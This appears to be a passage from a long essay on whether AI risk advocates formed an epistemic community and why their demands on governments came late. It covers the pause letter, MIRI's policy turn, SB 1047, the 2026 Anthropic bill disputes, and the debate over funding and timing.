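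Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI safety research needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research because it has to show that something will never happen. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for a program that labels photographs, but it might not be enough for an AI's behavior if the remaining cases include a catastrophe. Navaie proposes eight principles, including publishing failures along with successes and having hostile outsiders try to reproduce any major safety claim.

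Navaie examined ten papers to see what researchers do now. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one was adequately transparent, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie assessed it alone. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%, but independent checks are evidently uncommon. A larger study, with a second person assessing each paper, is under way.

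These results show that the field has low standards by Navaie's criteria, but not that it lacks shared standards. Haas lets a community's members decide what counts as good evidence, so if all ten papers lack outside verification, the researchers may simply agree that they don't need it. The uneven use of worst-case tests is stronger evidence of disagreement. All four papers on robustness or on deliberately attacking AI systems reported such tests, while none of the six on interpretability or on training AI with human feedback did. Some of this difference follows from the subjects, since researchers who study attacks can hardly avoid testing them, but it also means that some researchers treat as optional a check that others consider essential.

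The field's growth makes it hard to say when the third condition was met. In the 2000s SIAI's members mostly judged arguments by reasoning about machines that did not exist. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, calls this a "philosophy approach" and contrasts it with an engineering approach that starts from the failures of existing systems. When engineers joined in large numbers, the group became better at experiments but may have lost some of its earlier agreement about what counts as a good argument. So AI risk advocates may have met the third condition around 2005 but no longer met it in 2026, when many of them were already making demands on governments.

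### Belfield's common policy projects

In 2020 Belfield claimed that the "AI community" already had "common policy projects". He listed work on autonomous weapons, efforts to make companies and governments take ethics and safety seriously, and opposition to particular decisions by managers. If he is right, the policy condition was not met especially late.

Some of Cross's examples involved specific requests. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon promised not to work on them. That month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Anyone could check whether KAIST and Google had done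 what the signatories wanted. These requests count as policy goals in Cross's broad sense, but neither was a demand on a state.

Belfield also explained the community's successes using five factors that Cross had condensed from other scholars' findings on when epistemic communities persuade decision-makers. The table's middle column gives Belfield's assessment. The last column applies the same factors to demands about superhuman AI, which he did not consider separately.

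| Factor that helps a community persuade | AI community in 2020, according to Belfield | Demands about superhuman AI in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Favourable, since AI was new, complex and increasingly prominent | Very uncertain, but few politicians were interested |
| Members can reach decision-makers and anticipate what they will do | Favourable in both companies and governments | Good access to some company heads, less to governments |
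| The issue has respected data, and the goals suit existing institutions | Mostly favourable, with data on bias and errors but little on the effects of autonomous weapons | No direct data on machines that did not yet exist |
| Members act early, or at a technical stage of policymaking | Favourable, because they had helped set the terms of debate since 2015 | Favourable, since there were hardly any laws to change |
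| Members are credible and more united than their rivals | Fairly favourable, though military work divided them | Unfavourable, because they disagreed about whether regulation would help |

The factors can help explain why an epistemic community persuades people, but they do not establish that one exists. A group could have access to ministers without having a policy to propose, for example. Belfield asserts that the AI community shared causal beliefs, standards of evidence and policy projects, but his examples support the third claim much better than the first two. Field's later survey found AI experts divided over whether advanced AI would be controllable, although most of the campaigns Belfield described were about other issues.

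The bigger difficulty is that his definition of the community includes researchers, engineers, students, charity workers, campaigners and some other technology workers, which makes it far larger than the group of AI risk advocates. A Google employee in this community could oppose Project Maven out of pacifism and think superintelligence was nonsense. Members could have different occupations. Cross notes that one of the original case studies described a community that included journalists, lawyers and officials. But they had to agree on what they were trying to achieve and why.

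Belfield offers a second explanation for the successes at Google, which has little to do with shared knowledge. AI specialists were scarce and expensive to replace, so managers had reason to fear that they would leave. A strike by train drivers works in much the same way, even if the drivers know no more about transport policy than the minister does.

His argument is strongest for autonomous weapons. AI risk advocates helped organise the letter of July 2015 and had their own reasons for wanting a treaty. They therefore shared at least one policy project with the wider AI community before most of them agreed on any request about superintelligence.

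### Demands after ChatGPT

The largest attempt to slow AI development came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world.

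The letter was partly a demand on states, though the signatories named no particular government and wanted governments to act only if the companies refused. Outsiders could easily have checked whether a government had declared a moratorium, but would have found it harder to tell which systems it covered, because the letter gave no method for comparing a new system with GPT-4.

Leading AI risk advocates disagreed about whether the letter asked for too much or too little. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Neither did Yudkowsky, who thought it asked for too little. A week later he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The companies did not pause, and Frazier concludes that the letter did nothing to slow AI's momentum.

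The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, came much closer to unanimity that May with a single 22-word sentence stating that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of the three companies that had stayed away from the pause letter. Signing committed them to very little, because the sentence assigned no task to anyone. It was therefore a statement of principles on the five-step scale.

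Politicians nevertheless responded quickly. Less than two weeks later, according to Fisher and Severini, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed initiatives on global AI governance and presented them as an answer to the experts' warning. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) record that the president of the European Commission also mentioned the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The statement's vague wording had made it easier to gather famous signatures, which helped it reach people in power. The vague wording also let those people decide for themselves how to respond.

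The Center for AI Safety then helped draft SB 1047, according to Bareis and colleagues. Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024. This demand was addressed to a particular legislature and came with a full legal text. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said, after winning some amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 1047 is a better candidate than the pause letter for the first demand about advanced AI itself to win broad support from AI risk advocates, though the most powerful companies were split over it.

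### MIRI's reversal

No organisation changed its position more than MIRI, which under its earlier name had rejected both regulation and relinquishment. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It no longer expected AI safety research to succeed in time, and wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. This was close to the relinquishment Joy had proposed in 2000, except that MIRI would let development resume once people understood the technology well enough.

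In May 2025 two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that compares four courses the world might take. Countries could build the legal and technical means to halt AI development and then use them. The United States could race to build superintelligence in a national project. Governments could regulate companies lightly. Or countries could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher preferred the first. The agenda is governance research, since most of it consists of questions for further study, but its conclusion is much more definite than those of the research agendas of the 2010s.

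MIRI followed it that November with a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the computation used to train AI, track the chips and prohibit some kinds of research. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had issued a challenge twenty-two years earlier to name one enforceable regulation, and the institute was now attempting to do so itself. Like Hibbard's draft, the treaty relies on limits on computing power and controls on chips, but it does not prescribe what goals an AI should have.

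### The superintelligence statement and the protests

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition, which brought the Future of Life Institute close to MIRI's position. The statement named no government, but only governments can prohibit a technology. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, though in 2023 they had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

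Many of the other famous signatories, such as Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, were not AI experts. Their support might well impress politicians, but it adds nothing to the group's knowledge of AI. If the demand gets its influence from that kind of support, its backers look more like a social movement than an epistemic community.

Some campaigners have taken their demands directly to companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protests against superintelligence whose demands were "hedged" and partly directed at chief executives. It argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action. Protesters seeking a conditional promise from a company and researchers seeking a treaty between governments may agree on the danger, but they have no common demand for governments.

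### The disputes of late 2026

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators of AI systems would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Even a well-informed regulator might be unable to show this, because many of the dangers AI risk advocates describe come with little warning or develop over years.

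The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Despite their argument, Anthropic and its critics both wanted Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. In 2001, SIAI had expected such regulation to do harm. But a community shares a demand only if its members want the same action, and the two sides disagreed about who should be able to stop a dangerous model and on what evidence. A defender of Anthropic could say that a weak law that passes does more good than a strong one that fails. Its critics could answer that a weak law might be worse than none if it replaced stricter state rules.

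On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. As The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports, the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

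This is good evidence of a split between leading organisations, but only weak evidence that the signatories were united. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. An accelerationist might sign because Anthropic's warnings seem hypocritical, and a safety researcher because the company has not acted on them. They could agree that Anthropic is unsafe but want opposite things from Congress.

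Factions can disagree and still share a demand, as Adler's arms controllers did. The nearest equivalent for AI may be SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and advocacy groups worried about advanced AI sponsored it. The law requires far less than MIRI wants, but the missile treaty also fell far short of full disarmament.

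### How the answer depends on the reading and the membership

On the loose reading of Haas, research meant to prevent harm is already a policy enterprise. On that reading, SIAI had one from about 2001, when it was working on Friendly AI and promoting selective support, so policy came no later than the other conditions and may have come before some of them. In his 2002 article on existential risk, Bostrom recommended an international framework for action and a readiness for pre-emptive action as a last resort. This was only one person's proposal on the five-step scale, but it shows that people could think about governments before there was a settled theory of AI.

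The strict reading gives later dates, which vary with who belongs to the community.

| Who counts as a member | First definite request with organised backing | A demand on states that members share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and its closest supporters | 2024, for an international halt | The same halt, though one organisation is hardly a community |
| AI risk advocates outside the AI companies | 2015 on weapons, 2023 on advanced AI | Arguably SB 1047 in 2024 or the proposed ban on superintelligence in 2025 |
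| AI risk advocates, including those who run AI companies | The same | Perhaps narrow rules such as SB 53, but none on whether to stop |
| Belfield's AI community | No later than 2015, on weapons | Nearly a weapons ban, but nothing on superintelligence |

Policy clearly came after values in the first three groups. It also came after causal beliefs, if a shared account of the danger is enough to meet that condition. If members must agree on which policies would help, the two conditions were met at about the same time, largely through a single change. The main reason to doubt that policy came last is the third condition, common standards of evidence. If the disputes over scheming and interpretability, and the uneven testing that Navaie found, mean that the field has no such standards, then AI risk advocates began making demands before they had met that condition.

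Nobody has settled the boundaries of the field either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. That would include a study of racial bias in hiring software and make the community nearly as wide as Belfield's. They find the definition appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

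Anthropic is the hardest case to judge because its founders have warned about advanced AI for years but also sell it. Its researchers would be as independent as the corporate ozone scientists in Haas's account if they supported a law that made the company lose its lead. The draft bill does not show whether they would, because a weak bill could reflect either the company's commercial interests or an honest guess about what Congress would pass.

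## Why demands on governments came late

Joy proposed relinquishment in 2000 and Hibbard drafted a licensing law in 2003, so AI risk advocates had policies to consider for about twenty years before many of them backed one. Advocates and their critics have explained the delay in at least seven ways. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | When people gave it |
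|---|---|---|
| Advocates did not know which policies would help | Demands follow agreement about policy | At the time, most fully in 2020 and 2021 |
| They expected a small team to build superintelligence very suddenly | People who expect gradual progress turn to governments sooner | At the time, from 2001 |
| They feared bad laws, or a race between states | They hold back even when officials ask for advice | At the time, from 2001 |
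| They distrusted politics | People with libertarian views make the fewest demands | Critics in 2008, many others from 2023 |
| They feared ridicule and the loss of AI researchers' goodwill | Demands follow support from respected scientists | Mostly from 2022 |
| Funders preferred research to advocacy | Campaigners exist but cannot get money | Mostly afterwards |
| Governments were not interested | Demands follow a shock that makes officials want advice | Mostly afterwards |

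What people wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 deserves more weight than what they wrote later, because by 2023 it was clear that politicians would listen to warnings about AI, and it was easy to forget how unlikely that had seemed. But even the earlier writing may not give people's real reasons. Someone who disliked politics or feared looking foolish might have said that the subject needed more research because that sounded more respectable.

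### Not knowing what to ask for

In 2020 Muehlhauser argued for doing research first because nobody knew which policies would help. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and had found very little consensus. They did not even agree whether faster progress in AI would make a catastrophe more likely.

In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, MichaelA and MaxRa sent a survey to 229 people who knew about AI governance, and 107 replied (*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, 2023). They asked for each person's overall plan for surviving the arrival of advanced AI and for opinions on funding 53 possible goals. The number of goals suggests that the field had not yet settled on a policy.

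Demands began while strategy was still unclear, so a lack of agreement does not seem enough to explain why they came late. The survey, published on 17 March 2023, still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. Five days later, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. In April, Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas on Open Philanthropy's website, warning that none had received enough scrutiny and that any could turn out to do harm. He said he was sharing them because many people had been asking for such ideas since the recent advances in AI, so he seems to have been responding to greater interest more than to new knowledge.

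### Expecting a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky's expectations about AI progress help explain SIAI's early position. He said at the time that the first AI past some threshold might determine the whole outcome, which would leave legislatures little to do. Hibbard expected slower progress and wanted regulation, which is consistent with this explanation.

This explanation works much less well after 2015. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how influence then shifted from MIRI towards people who expected AI to improve gradually. The leading figures were Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Gradual progress would make it more feasible to learn about governance as AI developed, so we would expect them to have turned to governments sooner than MIRI did. Instead, the field remained mostly technical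 until 2023, and its new leaders sought influence by working closely with AI companies.

MIRI's reversal in 2024 also fits this explanation poorly, because MIRI could lose hope in safety research and turn to governments without changing its mind about a sudden takeoff.

Beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive may have mattered more than beliefs about how suddenly it would arrive. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that the period of most important decisions, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He suggested that people spend years building credibility so that they could influence officials then. This was sensible advice for someone who expected a crisis in 2045, but ChatGPT came out in 2022.

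### Fear of making things worse

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority, though he thought it would be easy to do harm in this field. He warned that publicity could lead to inaccurate news stories, which might bring "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". He believed publicity had already distorted coverage to some degree.

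Some people doubted that even a successful slowdown would make the world safer. The philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote in 2015 that advanced AI could help people overcome other catastrophic risks, so a world that got it sooner would spend less time exposed to them. If those other risks carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk, and would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

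The fear of a race between states was more common. On 22 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which collected the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. Many of these people thought that if the United States held back, someone less careful would win the race. Grace replied with a simple game-theory model.

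Two countries each decide whether to build an advanced AI, which costs 1 unit. A country that builds one alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units, in addition to whatever they spent. The table shows one country's average result.

| Chance of disaster | It builds alone | Only its rival builds | Both build | Neither builds | Its best choice |
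|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −10 | −1 | 0 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | 0 | Copy the rival |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 | Never build |

If *p* is the chance of disaster, a country that builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* passes 45%. Above that level, neither country gains by building if the other holds back. Grace admits that she made the numbers up and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of an AI project. If a disaster counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the cut-off would fall to about 8%. In a survey she mentions, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%.

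In the game, the two countries can avoid a race, but only if both believe in the danger. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1% will build advanced AI regardless. This is a reason to warn other governments, which advocates could not do while they kept quiet for fear of starting a race.

Warnings can attract the wrong kind of interest, though. The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* predicted that intelligence agencies would hear claims about AI's power ten times louder than claims about its danger. It also warned that politicians might deal with a lesser problem and think they had finished. For instance, if a law required companies to stop users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers, the companies could solve that and keep building more powerful systems. The post's author has since partly changed their mind.

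Grace worried less about clumsy laws, because officials do not need to understand a technology to slow it down. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. This is good evidence that regulation can delay something valuable for decades, but it also makes regulation look harmful.

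If advocates were afraid that demands would backfire, they should have held back even when officials asked for advice, and to some extent they did. MIRI answered the White House's questions in 2016 without campaigning for a law, and when leaders wanted guidance in 2018, Dafoe responded with a research agenda. But advocates would have responded in much the same way if they did not know what to recommend.

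### Distrust of politics

This explanation is not purely hindsight, because Hughes had complained in 2008 of a libertarian bias among people who worked on catastrophic risks. The explanation became popular in 2023. In one online discussion, a commenter blamed the influence of Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" and the techno-optimistic libertarians among the rationalists, a community that grew up around his writing on how to think clearly. The essay is milder than its title, since Yudkowsky calls politics an important subject for rational thought, but a terrible one to practise on.

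Another participant, who broadly shared the libertarian outlook, pointed out that it should have led people to expect plenty of regulation. A libertarian might oppose such regulation, but one who thinks governments can't resist regulating frightening new technologies has no reason to assume they'll ignore AI.

Two of the more specific proposals came from people who thought governments regulated too much. Altman said so in the same 2015 post in which he asked for a new agency. Muehlhauser wrote in 2023 that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation, but he made an exception for AI because so many experts thought it might go extremely badly. Distrust of government did not stop everyone from asking it to act. But it may have influenced who joined the movement, and a group with few former officials would have found legislators harder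 to approach.

### Friends in the AI companies

Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" around slowing AI down. She quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Advocates were often friends with the people whose good opinion they risked losing. In *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (August 2022), an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community" who all went to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this. According to Grace, Alexander also listed the objection that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends whose goodwill helped ensure that AI companies took safety seriously.

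Grace did not accept that the request would betray AI researchers. She argued that they do not want to destroy the world, and that many of them already thought the danger was serious. Even if they took offence, somebody outside the AI safety community could make the request. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and a make-up artist at Sephora had ranted to her about it at length. These are only anecdotes, but they fit her guess that the firmest sceptics were intellectuals in circles close to the AI safety community.

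Advocates had gained respectability years before they made demands on governments, which weakens this explanation. By 2017 the heads of leading laboratories and many well-known scientists had signed the Asilomar principles, which called for strict controls on self-improving AI. If advocates had only been waiting for eminent support, they could have asked for a law then. Fear of losing the companies' goodwill is a more plausible explanation for the years after 2017, because many advocates depended on that goodwill for jobs and influence.

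Some of the hostility they feared did follow. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* lists press articles that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, criticism of its billionaire donors, and a movement in favour of faster AI development.

### Funding and the Center for AI Policy

Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk at $330 million by 2023, which made it the field's main funder. OpenAI was among the largest recipients, with $30 million. Critics say the grant helped speed up AI, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. After ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its spending on policy.

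Advocacy still received very little funding. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for about two years, estimated in 2025 that 2.5% of the money spent on AI safety went to direct advocacy, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year. The estimate is rough because many grants are private, and the employee thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%. The Center's executive director separately counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance.

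The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, drafted a law that would have required licences and independent audits for the most advanced AI, and persuaded three congressional offices to accept changes to their bills. The former employee blamed funders for demanding too much of advocacy groups and for preferring the academic work they knew. But the former employee also admitted that the Center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early over disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders had persuaded the former employee that these mistakes mattered more than they had first appeared to. Not every funder avoided advocacy, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Center several times.

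American tax law also contributed to the delay, because donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations cannot give to such groups at all. Some critics suspect that the funders' ties to AI companies also played a role. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, without pay or shares. But Anthropic did not exist before 2021, so ties to it cannot explain why advocates asked governments for so little before then.

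The Center's closure is also poor evidence about the original delay, because the organisation only started work after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. In 2021 Muehlhauser could not find enough good projects or suitable people to support. If lack of money had been the obstacle then, funders would have been turning campaigners away.

Earlier funding might have produced more advocates. By 2025 there were more than ten programmes to train AI safety researchers and none to train advocates. But Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it supported academic research, new institutions and training because it was uncertain which policies would help. On that account, its funding choices resulted from this uncertainty and were not a separate cause of the delay.

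### The autonomous weapons campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also concerned AI, but it sought a treaty from the start. Its founders organised before governments held their first expert talks on the subject. The AI researchers who joined them in 2015 asked for a ban without first agreeing on a precise definition.

Whatever they thought of politicians, the AI risk advocates who signed the 2015 letter were willing to demand a treaty from them. The Future of Life Institute was only about a year old when it helped organise the letter, so making such a demand did not require a large or experienced organisation.

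The signatories also cited the danger of an arms race as a reason for a ban, whereas advocates concerned with superintelligence often cited it as a reason to avoid publicity. One difference is that armies were already interested in autonomous weapons, so a warning was unlikely to give them the idea.

The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that advocates needed governments to ask first. But the Campaign's founders had experience with treaties and a weapon they could describe, while advocates worried about superintelligence had neither, so the comparison cannot show which of the two they mainly needed.

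### ChatGPT as a shock

Haas expected officials to turn to experts after a crisis, and he thought experts could cause the shock themselves when their findings reached the news. ChatGPT was an unusual shock because there had been no disaster. A company released a product, and millions of people could see for themselves what it did. The alarming stories came later, such as a *New York Times* reporter's account in early 2023 of a chatbot that tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

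The political response was quick. The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and funded AI safety research. This response, and Muehlhauser's remark that people had begun asking him for policies, are what we would expect if demands came late because governments had not been interested.

But some advocates had changed course before the shock. By December 2022, Grace had been making her case for "many months", and she noticed that other people had recently come to agree. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a forum discussion from 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described moving from technical work to public outreach during 2022. He expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine once models did well enough on a standard test of knowledge. He had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests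 were becoming anxious about AI. Hendrycks gave this account after events had proved him right, but the competition he ran in 2022 for written arguments about AI risk supports it.

Officials had also shown interest in AI before ChatGPT. The White House asked for the public's views in 2016, and Jason Matheny, who later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, co-chaired the task force that wrote a national plan for AI research that year. Advocates who wanted a law could have found somebody to ask, but not many legislators had a reason to care, since voters were much more concerned about the economy and health care.

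### What the evidence can and cannot separate

The reasons for the delay differed by period. SIAI's own published arguments explain almost all of it in the group's first decade, when SIAI expected a small team to decide the outcome and thought laws would probably make things worse. From 2015 to 2022, the people who held most of the money were unsure what to ask governments for and afraid of choosing badly. ChatGPT explains why so many people made demands in 2023, though support for making them was already growing.

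The evidence is weakest for distrust of politics as a general cause. Lack of money better explains why advocacy was weak after 2023 than why it was absent before then.

Uncertainty about policy and fear of backfire are almost impossible to separate as reasons for the delay, since Open Philanthropy combined both in the idea of "sign uncertainty". Fear of ridicule is also hard to distinguish from the lack of official interest after 2017, because ChatGPT reduced both within a few months. A clear test would be a government that wanted advice on superintelligence while most respectable people still ridiculed the idea. The White House came closest in 2016, though its report largely set aside fears about superintelligence.

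### Whether waiting was a mistake

The strongest argument for waiting is that earlier demands might have won bad measures, such as Hibbard's faulty happiness rule or secrecy between AI projects. One participant in the 2023 discussion added that most opportunities for outreach had not been worth taking when the movement was tiny and the public was thinking about other things.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, also defends the quieter work. He credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, and his examples include government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips. He funded some of that work, so he has an interest in its reputation, but the examples are real. Since they all involve influencing governments, they are better evidence for working discreetly than for leaving governments alone.

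Some of the backlash that advocates had feared came once they made demands. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* concludes that California's SB 1047 left behind "a galvanized opposition to AI safety policy", and it faults advocates for failing to protect President Biden's executive order from party politics. Earlier campaigns might have provoked the same opposition sooner and achieved less.

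Critics of the delay reply that it left advocates unprepared when people finally listened. A participant in the 2023 discussion who had chosen to work at an AI company recalled expecting advocates to make bolder requests gradually as they convinced more people. This participant would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen how suddenly opinion would change. For example, all twelve ideas on Muehlhauser's April 2023 list still needed detailed drafting. SB 1047 did not reach California's governor until September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

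By then the best opportunity may have passed. Leicht recalls in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 advocates were explaining AI to politicians who had few fixed opinions about it. Politicians later came to consider themselves informed and had less use for neutral experts. The change was plain at the Paris summit in early 2025, the successor to Britain's. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone quotes US vice president JD Vance telling the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." AI companies had meanwhile become much richer, so advocates faced stronger opponents than they would have in 2017.

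The number of years lost by waiting depends on whether earlier demands could have slowed AI at all. Grace thought even one extra year would be valuable because it would allow more safety research and another chance for public opinion to change. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in 2022. He thought that if the leading companies held back, weaker ones would catch up within a couple of years unless both hardware and software progress stopped everywhere.

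Failing to prepare a law is much harder to defend than deciding not to campaign for one, though both sides tend to treat the two as the same decision. Campaigning in 2017 might have provoked ridicule or a bad law, but an unpublished draft could not have. One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that such plans would have become outdated every couple of years, but paying a few lawyers to revise them would have cost very little compared with $330 million in grants.

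Whittlestone recommends preparing now, including by drafting blueprints for regulation that could not pass today but might after a future incident. Political interest has already partly returned. By October 2026, Congress had a major AI safety bill before it, as well as Anthropic's rival draft. Anyone who wants to start another group like the Center for AI Policy can ask for the internal documents its staff compiled before it closed.
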